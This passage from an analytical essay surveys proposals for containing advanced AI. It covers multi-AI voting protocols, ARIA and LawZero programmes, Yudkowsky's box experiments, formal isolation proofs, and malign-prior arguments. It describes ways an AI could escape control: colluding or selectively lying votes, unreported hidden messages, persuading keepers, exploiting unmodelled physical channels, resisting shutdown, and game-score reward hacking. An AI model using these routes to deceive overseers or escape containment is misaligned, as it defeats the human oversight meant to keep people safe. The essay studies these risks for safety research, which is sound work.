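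A theorem supports the comparison. Suppose there are ten AIs and each honest one votes wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two honest AIs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees 50% of the time. A threshold of 66% agreement then separates the two kinds of pair, and after 200 votes the protocol identifies all the honest AIs and no others with at least 98.9% probability.

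The design depends almost entirely on the 50% assumption, which could fail in simple ways. AIs with the goal of getting any other AI released could each vote to accept every argument. They would always agree with one another without exchanging a message, and if there were enough of them, their votes would determine what counted as true. An AI could also vote honestly 199 times and lie only about the argument that mattered. It would agree with honest AIs about 82% of the time and keep its high reputation. If several AIs had the same reason to lie about that argument, they could release a dangerous AI.

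Negozio relies on large rewards for reporting hidden messages, and adds that nobody can receive a message without detecting it. But the intended reader could detect a message and choose not to report it. As an extra precaution, several separate groups could run the protocol, and each group's candidate would inspect the other groups' records before anything was released. If at least one candidate were aligned, that would be enough to stop a bad release.

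A wrong vote here is worse than a gatekeeper's wrong approval, because it frees a superintelligence instead of permitting one action. The protocol also needs many boxes, which Negozio acknowledges raises the chance that at least one AI escapes. With 20 boxes and an independent 1% chance of escape from each, that chance is about 18%. The paper does not explain how to build the boxes or how to make the AIs different enough. The protocol therefore assumes that containment works and adds a way of judging the AIs inside, so it does little for people who doubt that containment will work.

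### Progress by late 2026

ARIA has moved away from the original gatekeeper plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have adapted AI models for the work. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the necessary abilities soon. In May 2026 the new programme director, Ammann, wrote in an updated plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million had gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. Ammann added that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

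ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total funding, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Some of this work concerns containing AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann's plan gives goals for it but no measured results. The plan's evidence that proofs can work comes from an earlier American military programme, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence for proofs about software, but it does not show that anyone can write a specification for an AI acting in society.

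Ammann also writes that how much help the programme can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". Proof checking lets people use an AI without trusting it blindly, but a model that tried to obstruct the work could still slow it down or make it useless.

Bengio continues this work at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025, which had about 30 employees by February 2026. Its main result so far is the theoretical argument published in July. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The design still lacks a finished method for separating claims from facts in the training data. Bengio also told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is partly why LawZero has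 a prominent board to oversee it.

LawZero is now trying to build agents on top of the Predictor. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio believes this can be done without losing the safety guarantees. The July theorem does not cover such agents. According to Wiblin, critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter because leading models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match.

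## The case against relying on containment

Like Negozio's protocol, most of the other designs depend on a boundary holding. Sceptics think developers should not rely on one to hold against an AI much more capable than they are. If a design needs a seal against its own AI, the developers have already built an AI with a reason to look for a way through. The AI needs to find only one way, and the people at the boundary may provide it. The developers can keep restricting what gets out, but a seal tight enough to be safe may let out nothing useful.

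### Building something that has to be held back

Yudkowsky made the argument about aims on Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that designers should ensure from the start that an AGI and its operators never come into conflict. It treats an AI as a search for strategies that achieve its goal. If internet access would help, the search will include ways of getting it. Designers who disconnect the computer leave that search running and hope it finds nothing. They are betting that they have thought of every kind of strategy the AI might consider, and they can't be confident of that even if they have.

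Yudkowsky argues that designers should build an AI that never starts searching for a way around its containment, since everything it computes follows from something they built. A related test on Arbital is whether the AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful. If it would, only its lack of power prevents the disaster.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches: directing an AI towards the right actions, limiting it so that it never thinks about a dangerous subject, and opposing it by trying to make its dangerous plans fail. Yudkowsky prefers the first two. Hubinger's STEM AI is an attempt at limiting, and BoMAI and Bengio's Predictor are largely attempts to remove the reason for conflict. The objection applies most directly to Christiano's encrypted box, which assumes nothing about the AI's aims.

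Arbital still recommends disconnecting any AI under development, however safe it seems, and compares the box to the containment shell of a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell without expecting the core to melt. If an AI tried to get out, its operators should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed. *Niceness is the first line of defense*, also on Arbital, advises designers to work at first as if the box did not exist, so that it doesn't distract them from the AI's aims.

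Nobody knows how to follow the principle, and Arbital itself calls this a major open problem. For example, an AI whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Each attempt to correct this creates a different conflict. If designers make the AI want an off switch to exist, it may keep the switch but prevent anyone from pressing it. If they make it want people to press the switch whenever they wish to, it may try to change what people wish.

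Developers may also build such a search without realising it. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AGI trained only to get high scores in a video game. To the AGI, a flaw in the game's software would be as much a part of the game as running and jumping. If exploiting flaws kept raising its score, it might go on to interfere with the computer running the game, without any hostility towards people. Its developers might have taken no precautions, because they thought they were training a game player. Yudkowsky's advice to put the effort into the AI's aims is sound, but developers can rely on it alone only if they can tell whether they have succeeded, and a box is useful mainly because they may not be able to tell.

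### One missed channel is enough

Even careful builders are likely to miss something. If a system has 200 possible channels and the builders have an independent 99% chance of closing each one, they have only about a 13% chance of closing them all. An AI that can look for the weakest point will also do better than one that tries channels at random.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that differences in speed make the contest still more unequal. He was answering the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines well enough to examine and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. For every hour the masters spent on a reply, the prisoner would have about 114 years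 to prepare the next message. Given years to think, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to free the prisoner. Vinge concluded that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

That prisoner is only a fast human mind. Vinge expected a mind that was better in kind, not just faster, to be far harder to contain. He doubted, for example, that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years.

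The argument from speed works well against any arrangement in which people hold a long conversation with an AI and act on what it tells them, but it is weaker against designs that limit the conversation. The prisoner in Vinge's example escapes by giving advice, which is permitted, and the masters can decide how much of it to take. The AI in Christiano's encrypted box never sees how the operators react. Encryption may also slow the AI by as much as a million times, which could cancel the whole speed advantage in Vinge's example. Extra thinking time can't reveal facts about the operators for which the AI has no evidence, though it can still help the AI find a flaw in the seal or write one very effective answer.

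In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong accepted that an oracle might persuade people to let it out, but he still thought a good physical box would rule out many other methods of escape, especially those that require manufacturing equipment. Persuasion would then be the main danger.

### The people at the boundary

Three of the five keepers in Yudkowsky's role-playing games gave in to argument. Yudkowsky played the first in March 2002 against Nathan Russell and the second that July against David McFadzean, and both let him out. They had agreed beforehand only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and said he had voluntarily followed the AI's part of them in both games:

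- The person playing the AI may say anything within the game, including lies, but may not offer or threaten anything real.
- The keeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the keeper into typing the words does not count.
- The keeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist in any way, including by simply refusing to be convinced.
- One keeper has sole power to release the AI and may not consult friends.
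- If the keeper tests the AI or something it has invented, the AI's player decides the result.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

According to these rules, Yudkowsky would have paid the keeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the keeper had kept the AI in. A footnote to the later page *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* gives the same winner but describes a bet in which the keeper risked $20 and Yudkowsky risked nothing.

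Yudkowsky won both of his small-stakes games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

The two groups of keepers differed in more than how much they had to lose, so the results don't show that a keeper with enough at stake will hold out. The first two had said they could not imagine being persuaded, whereas Yudkowsky thought the later ones were mostly curious. The keeper who released him in a high-stakes game later said they had tried to be indifferent to the money, and still supported boxing.

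Even if the keepers had been a random sample, three wins out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. And because the conversations are secret, no one can judge whether the same arguments would work on a trained operator. Yudkowsky wanted them kept secret so that critics couldn't read them and decide they would have resisted. That is a reasonable condition for a bet, but it makes the games much less useful as research, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

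Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two wins and proposed changes to the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game from the gatekeeper's side. These accounts add little to the estimate, because players choose which games to write about and surprising results make better stories.

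The games show that people can be wrong when they say nothing could persuade them, but not that a real laboratory would release its AI. The rules exclude an obvious precaution, requiring several people to agree before the AI is released. A real keeper would also have much more to lose, though a real AI might be able to offer a cure for a disease.

More systematic evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which found that leading language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than expert human persuaders, including elite debaters. In three of the studies, the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, and in a fourth, to emphasise what an individual donation would achieve. Changing an opinion or encouraging a donation is much easier than getting a trained operator to break a rule, so these results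 can't be used to estimate how often a laboratory's keepers would fail. But they do mean that an AI can argue better than the person guarding it without being superintelligent.

### Would anything useful get out?

A laboratory could try to keep an AI from persuading people by releasing very little of its output. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this idea in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They agree that developers could easily stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near them, but the AI would then be "safe, but useless".

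Suppose the AI can talk to one person, Alice, and she uses its advice to build technology nobody else could have invented. She will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can, in effect, act in the world through her. Choosing someone very hard to manipulate would not solve this problem, because the AI doesn't need to persuade her to release it.

Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes the central difficulty as finding a channel that can't be used to manipulate people but carries information important enough to change the course of events. It seems possible to build a box that reports only whether given theorems have proofs in standard set theory, but nobody knows how to save the world with that information. Babcock and colleagues, who favour containment, accept that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would severely reduce its usefulness. Vinge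 made a similar point about building rules into the machine itself. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, which competitors would then prefer.

The example of Alice is convincing for inventions far beyond human understanding, unless people can check them without trusting the AI. It is less convincing as evidence that safety disappears as soon as anything useful gets out. An AI that supplies one short proof has much less influence than one that advises an engineer for years. Arbital's standard is also very high, since information can be worth having without changing the fate of the world. A box used for testing can be useful even if nobody acts on the AI's answers, because researchers want to learn about the AI itself. They still have to look at what it does, but they don't have to build anything it designs.

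### Can a program predict which programs are harmful?

A mathematical result appears more decisive. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They imagine a controller that can read any program and its input, block the program if running it would harm people, and otherwise let it run. The controller would need a procedure that always finishes and always correctly determines whether the program would cause harm, and they prove that no such procedure exists.

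Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, stopping if predicted to run forever and running forever if predicted to stop. The prediction would be wrong either way.

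Alfonseca and colleagues turn a question about stopping into a question about harm:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. It therefore causes harm exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. A procedure that could always recognise harm could therefore always tell whether *T* stops, which Turing proved impossible.

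Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote in November 2026. Watching the program behave well for a million steps would not settle whether it is safe.

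Alfonseca and colleagues apply their theorem to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on any input and take at least one harmful action. They conclude that, at best, people will have to accept some small rate of error when judging whether a machine is harmful.

However, the theorem is about predicting what a program will do, and a barrier can contain a program without anyone making that prediction. The theorem also requires the controller to allow every harmless program, which the gatekeeper that Dalrymple and colleagues propose doesn't have to do. If the gatekeeper's proofs are sound and describe the world correctly, it will err only by blocking something harmless.

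Pérez-Acle's results show more precisely what that caution excludes. Watching a program can reveal that it has broken a prohibition, but no finite set of rules with checkable evidence can certify every program that never will. If the rules are *n* bits long and never approve an unsafe program, they fail to approve some safe program that is only about *n* bits long. A gatekeeper can still use a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, provided it isn't required to allow every safe program.

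Leaks are harder to judge than forbidden actions. Suppose a program must publish the same report whatever secret it has read. In general, an observer can't confirm either obedience or violation, because they can't tell whether a report has ended or is only slow to continue. A time limit makes every case checkable, but for some programs the check takes almost as long as the limit. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases are rare unless someone constructs them on purpose. This finding should reassure ordinary software engineers more than people guarding a hostile AI, which might construct such cases.

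### Using only programs with a proof

The main reply to Alfonseca and colleagues is that developers don't have to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially one they have designed to make this easier, just as people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

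Building on this, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers build AIs only from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Developers would also require every AI to stop after a finite number of steps. Safety would then come from how they built the AI, and they would not have to establish it afterwards for a system of unknown design.

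Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply and rejected it. They argue that a superintelligence would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and information about the whole state of the world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Existing methods of proof, they say, work only for much more restricted programs. CSER answers that even an AI that outperformed people at every task they routinely face would not have to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they do.

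CSER is right that the theorem does not rule out a safe superintelligence. But as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, current proof methods are far from covering such a system. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a proof about a system may not hold after the system changes. He accepts that people can in principle verify a fixed, finite system, though the computation may be far too long to carry out. But he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. Having a second AGI supervise the first does not help, because the supervisor then needs verifying too. He concludes that lasting certification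 is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing, which he regards as narrow AI.

Developers could still forbid self-modification or accept only changes that come with a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably describes such restrictions, and boxing itself, as sacrifices of generality, speed or certainty, but this doesn't show that a restricted system would be too weak to be useful. That depends on how many valuable changes people could prove safe.

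### Containment as one layer

Babcock and colleagues say that none of the containment mechanisms they examined is enough by itself. They propose several layers, arranged so that an AI can attack an outer layer only after it has broken the ones inside. Monitors in the outer layers would look for signs of an attack, so that developers could shut the AI down before it got further. But extra layers help less if whatever lets the AI deceive one monitor also works on the next.

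They divide containment into light, medium and heavy, according to how much it interferes with development. Light measures take about as much work as adding a software library, while heavy ones seriously reduce the AI's performance or usefulness. In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for the research of the time, but probably not for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. Most earlier work was on heavy containment, which they thought competitive projects would find too burdensome. They wanted to know how much protection the lighter kinds could provide.

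Layers can also give researchers time to learn. Babcock and colleagues want a container that lets them repeat a test exactly, with more instruments attached, to find out why the AI did something strange. If a moderately capable AI tries to get out and fails, its developers learn that something is wrong with its aims while they can still correct them. Yudkowsky's reactor comparison is compatible with this use of a box, so the two sides disagree less about whether to build one than about how much to depend on it.

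Armstrong proposed adding further checks to an oracle's box. Its owners could ask only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then test a random selection of its answers, chosen only after it had replied. If they tested 1,000 answers and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its answers to such questions were wrong. The test is much less informative about harder questions, and an AI that lied only once, when it mattered most, would probably pass.

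Roman Yampolskiy, one of Babcock's co-authors, now argues that people cannot control a superintelligence permanently. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, sets out his reasoning from an interview. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to have no faults for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a disaster. His argument is compatible with the 2016 case for layers, which was mainly about testing early systems safely, but it counts against any plan that needs containment to work forever.

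Developers who use layers for a limited time also need to know when an AI has outgrown them. One method is to leave something valuable where the AI can reach it only by breaking a rule, and watch whether the AI takes it. Armstrong thought this test important during an oracle's early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise such an obvious trap. An AI that leaves the bait alone may have no wish to break the rules, or it may have realised that someone is watching.

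## Can the boundary be specified?

Sealing off an AI relies on a description of the seal, such as a list of channels, a proof about software or a plan of a room. Any guarantee based on that description applies to the real system only if the two match. Supporters of containment think a careful description can match closely enough to be useful, while sceptics expect a capable AI to find the places where it doesn't. A reverse box raises a similar dispute, because its description has to pick out a particular person.

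### Three ways to write a boundary down

Computer scientists often define isolation by a rule called noninterference, under which nothing done inside the boundary changes what anyone can see outside it. To check the rule, they compare two runs that differ only in what happens inside. Suppose a sealed program holds either a 0 or a 1, and a screen outside shows a number. The system obeys the rule if the screen shows the same number in both cases, and breaks it if the numbers differ, even if nobody meant to send a message.

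Taken strictly, this rule would stop an oracle from ever answering. A looser version, intransitive noninterference, lets information move only along routes that the designers list. An AI's answer could then go to a checker, and the checker's verdict to a person, with no direct route from the AI to the person. Both versions depend on how we define what an observer can see. If the definition covers the number on the screen but not when it appears, two runs that show the same number count as identical even if one took an hour longer.

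Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI's room with a causal diagram instead. Each node stands for a fact, such as the state of the room or the current reward, and arrows run from each fact to the facts it directly affects. Formally, the missing arrows mean that someone who knows a node's direct causes can learn nothing more about it from any other node, except from its effects. For example, if rain makes a road wet and a wet road causes skids, someone who knows the road is wet learns nothing more about the risk of a skid from hearing that it rained. In the diagram, no path runs from the AI's actions through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

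Each arrow missing from the diagram is a claim about the real room. Cohen and colleagues design theirs to be opaque to "all known ways that information can traverse space". In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen listed these as moving matter, light and gravitational waves, and said that if anyone discovered another, people should shut BoMAI down or change the room. One reader still would not have trusted the room to contain a superintelligence, because an unknown channel could affect the outside world even if nobody was listening to it. Another advised Cohen to present the closed door's tightness as a requirement for the builders, so that nobody would mistake it for an assumption. The diagram also omits what the AI believes, and that omission led to the problem of the stored reward.

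A boundary can also be a surface in a world-model. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens everything inside it from everything outside:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

Someone who knows the current and past temperatures of a closed refrigerator's walls can predict the temperature of the milk inside. Knowing the temperature of the kitchen as well would not improve the prediction.

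Designers could use a blanket to limit what an AI cares about. For example, they could draw one around a warehouse and ask the AI to turn the contents into something that takes in water and gives out electricity and helium. The AI would plan a fusion plant without considering anything beyond the walls. But a blanket only marks where influence crosses and doesn't block it. A plant that fits the description might also leak radiation or poison a river, and the designers would have to think of each such danger and add a limit. They also have to define the blanket in a particular model's variables. If the AI later learns a better model with different variables, the old surface may have no exact equivalent in it.

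All of these definitions require the designers to list what matters, whether that is everything an observer can see, everything that can affect a reward or every variable in a model. The designers can then prove mathematically that the boundary holds for everything on the list, but confirming that the list is complete requires knowledge of the real system.

### A proof and its assumptions

Such a proof exists for seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. *seL4: from general purpose to a proof of information flow enforcement* presents a proof that the kernel can keep programs isolated from one another, in a form of intransitive noninterference. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that people actually run. Earlier proofs of information-flow security for kernels did not apply to the code itself, so a programming mistake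 could have made them irrelevant.

The researchers assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were all correct. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the work, add conditions on the kernel's use. Devices may not read or write memory directly, the kernel may not pass on their interrupts, and nobody may rearrange the communication channels between the isolated parts. The theorem does not cover timing.

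Later work shortened the list. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the machine code on supported processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. People have reviewed a few low-level parts by hand, such as cache handling, but these could still contain faults. The proof covers all storage channels inside the kernel but still not timing channels, and the developers write that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

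This is good evidence for the view that engineers can specify a boundary. The developers wrote down their assumptions and turned one into something a tool could verify. However, the conclusion applies only to channels in their model of the hardware, which they know leaves some out. A kernel is also one of the easier parts of a box to describe, and nobody has a comparable model of a building, its power supply and the person inside it.

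### The circuit that became a radio

A description can miss something important even when nothing is trying to get around it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to "breed" an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. An evolutionary program tried circuits made of real components, kept the ones that did best and varied them. One of the successful circuits acted as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby instead of generating its own.

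Bird and Layzell attribute this to the conditions of the experiment. The circuits developed in the real world, where their components responded to many features of the surroundings, and nothing restricted the components to the roles the experimenters had planned for them. Bird and Layzell doubt that a simulation could produce new sensors in this way, since a simulated component has only the properties its programmers gave it. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the circuits that oscillated as intended were hard to understand afterwards.

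The experiment shows only that blind selection, with no knowledge of physics and no wish to escape, can exploit a physical property missing from the designers' description. A system that understood physics should be able to find more of them. But nobody had tried to isolate the circuit, so the result doesn't show how well a deliberate barrier would hold. Bird later wrote that the behaviour was possible only because the builders had relaxed many of the usual engineering constraints. The restrictions on seL4 are constraints of this kind, and they make a system less useful but easier to describe.

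### Drawing a boundary around a person

The goal Christiano wrote out in 2012 depends on a different kind of boundary. The goal defines a person as the simplest program that reproduces their recorded responses. Christiano had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) that this program might not be the person at all.

"Simplest" here means shortest. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more initial probability, and the best-known version is named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines it by giving the hypothesis with number *i* the weight 2^−*K*(*i*), where *K*(*i*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out *i*. Each additional bit halves the weight. If two programs fit the data equally well, the shorter one gets about a million times the weight of the other if it is 20 bits shorter, and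 about a trillion times if it is 40 bits shorter.

Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, compares four programs that could predict what someone will type next:

- one that simulates the person and their immediate surroundings;
- one that simulates the whole Earth;
- one that simulates the entire universe from the beginning;
- one that simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours.

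A program that describes a human brain directly has to contain an enormous amount of detail, while the laws and starting state of the universe may take far fewer bits to describe. A simulation of the universe would take extremely long to run, but this prior ignores running time. The universe program also needs an address, a rule for finding one person's typing in all of space and time, and Xu expects that rule to be complicated. Suppose, for illustration, that the universe takes 1,000 bits, the address 2,000 and a direct description of the person a million. The universe with an address would then be shorter by 997,000 bits.

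A program that consists of a universe and an address would predict the person perfectly, but no separate part of it would be the person. Christiano's next step was to put the model of the person in an imaginary environment with vast computing power, and such a program offers no obvious way to do this. He also considered an agent with far greater resources that simulates the person. It could predict the recorded experiment, or alter the person's surroundings and so control what the record contained.

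### Programs with inhabitants

Xu's last program is more worrying because it may contain agents with aims of their own. Christiano gave a concrete version of the argument in the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. He imagined a very long-lived civilisation that discovers that a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) with only 22 states could produce its entire physics. Its members suspect they exist inside somebody else's calculation that uses a simplicity prior. They devote a tiny part of their resources to working out who might run such a calculation, what data it would use and which features of their own world it might read as output. Then they make those features match the data.

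As long as the civilisation's predictions are correct, the program that contains it keeps its weight. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, the civilisation can change that prediction to suit itself, though it never finds out whether this worked. Christiano thought the attempt would take few resources. Even a 1% probability that the civilisation would try it would lower the program's weight by only about 7 bits, because 1% is close to 1/128, or 2^-7.

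The program is hard to rule out by length because it contains only simple physics. The inhabitants devise the deception themselves, so the program needs no instructions for it. Xu guesses that a simple universe with intelligent life, together with a rule for reading its output, might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The data in an important decision might contain a million bytes of information that any successful program has to account for.

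The inhabitants also gain by being selective. If they care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes that might use such a prior, they can concentrate their predictions there and gain about 20 to 30 bits. If they care about only one decision in a thousand, they gain about 10 more. These figures are guesses, and moderate errors in them could change which program gets the most weight, because every 10 bits multiplies a program's weight by about a thousand.

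### Wei Dai's aliens

Wei Dai used a similar argument against BoMAI, and Cohen awarded it $120, the largest prize offered for helpful comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. At the time, BoMAI's prior penalised slow world-models. An ordinary computer is thought to need exponentially more time to simulate quantum physics exactly, so for a long time BoMAI would favour faster, approximate models of its operator. Dai suggested that the best of these might simulate an alien superintelligence that had invented good approximations for its own reasons. The superintelligence would predict the operator accurately until BoMAI relied on that model, then use BoMAI's output to manipulate the operator.

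Cohen replied that the aliens' prediction method would beat the aliens, because running it directly is faster than simulating someone who runs it. Dai answered that the method might need a much longer description than the aliens would. He imagined a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence with a reason to go there, because a list of all the inventions it would need would be far longer.

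Christiano supported Dai with an argument about program length. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to specify and a good, fast approximation takes 10,000. A program that contains scientists needs little more than the 1,000 bits for physics, rather than the full 10,000, because the scientists work out the approximation themselves.

Cohen thought a program that did the science and had no other aims would be shorter still. When Christiano asked for an example, Cohen had no particular algorithm in mind, but noted that many powerful algorithms have short descriptions. He pointed out that BoMAI acts on its single most probable model, so the aliens' model would have to rank first. He thought such groups might be able to take over a system that averages over many models if they had only a fiftieth of the total weight.

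Even so, Cohen put the chance that such programs would dominate the version under discussion at about one in five, and accepted that this was very high. The published version penalises memory instead of time. That should count against simulating a civilisation during an episode, but its inhabitants could do much of their planning between episodes, when memory is unlimited.

### Could the inhabitants succeed?

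Cohen later raised a different objection, that the inhabitants could not know which part of their world anyone would read. In his example, the machine that runs their universe has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Their physics would be the same in every case, so they could not find out by experiment which instructions the machine has. They would be guessing among 3^80 possibilities, about 127 bits of missing information. Cohen concluded that sensible agents would not bother guessing, and that a program whose agents did would need extra bits to make them behave so oddly.

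Christiano replied that the honest program has a similar handicap. A rule that finds one particular camera on Earth is also very complicated, and nobody designed the camera to be easy to find. The inhabitants could choose features that a short rule would pick out, such as the most energetic events in their universe, and could control many of them at once. He seems right that only the difference between the two handicaps matters. But no one has calculated that difference, so the 127 bits do not settle the question.

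*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the inhabitants could work out what to do. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, so agents inside a program could not simulate anyone using it. They could simulate people who used a practical substitute, but that substitute would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates whole universes is extremely slow. The inhabitants might therefore be able to influence only a calculation they cannot predict.

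One commenter answered that influencing a choice does not require reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. A rough understanding is sometimes enough, then, but it is less clear that it would be enough here, where the inhabitants must also predict a long series of data almost without error.

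Bengio and colleagues address the argument because their Scientist AI also gives shorter theories a higher initial probability. They calculate that 10 extra bits of hidden instructions would cut a theory's initial probability by a factor of 1,024, and they expect an elaborate hidden agenda to need many more. Such an agenda would also tend to make the theory's predictions worse. This reasoning is persuasive for their design, in which a theory is a set of variables with a few direct causes each, and an agent would have to be added to it. It does not apply to the agents Xu describes, which arise from the physics and add nothing to the program's length. Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

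The arithmetic is limited because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and changing the language can easily alter a comparison by more than 20 bits. Defenders usually reply that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. They also answer the complaint that nobody can compute the prior by pointing to approximations that a computer can run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two replies conflict, because the approximations do not always converge.

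No computer can use the exact prior, so the argument is not a prediction about any existing AI. It is a more serious problem for a definition like Christiano's, which refers to the simplest program regardless of running time. Recording more of the person's behaviour would not reliably help, because a rival program that predicts well would predict the new recordings too. Designers could penalise running time. They could also accept only programs that represent a person in a room, but they would then have to define a person in a room, which is the boundary they hoped to get from the data.

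### An AI made of the same matter as its surroundings

Most theories of rational agents assume a boundary between the agent and its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this assumption by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, with no screen or controller separating her from it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. She is too small to hold a complete model of that world, and she can change herself as well as her surroundings.

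Like Alexei, AIXI, the theoretical agent from which Cohen and colleagues developed BoMAI, cannot be part of any environment it considers. Those environments are the ones a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI itself. BoMAI's proofs have a similar difficulty because they need a model of the true environment, and a real computer is only a small part of that environment.

A real AI is in Emmy's position. Its thinking consists of electrical activity in chips that draw power and give off heat, and nothing in physics marks where the AI stops and the room begins. A deterministic program has an exact boundary as a mathematical object, but the machine that runs it does not.

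Copies of an AI make the boundary harder to specify. If two AIs have the same code and the same experiences, each may reason as if its decision controlled both, even with a wall between them. Yudkowsky had a related worry that the separately rewarded AIs in Christiano's series might cooperate without exchanging a message. So even a fully accurate physical description of the wall could give the wrong number of independent agents.

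Containment can be useful even without an exact boundary. A refrigerator has no exact edge at the scale of atoms either, and it still keeps milk cold. An approximate boundary is good enough when nothing is searching for differences between its description and the real thing.

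## Can an answer be checked without trusting its author?

A contained AI is useful only if something it produces gets out. Supporters of containment hope that people can check its answers without trusting it, and this works best for mathematical proofs. In 2010 Christiano imagined getting answers from a hostile genie, and his example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI, Claude.

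The proof is about 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half. Within a day, people who had read almost none of it were confident it was correct.

### A proof that nobody has to read

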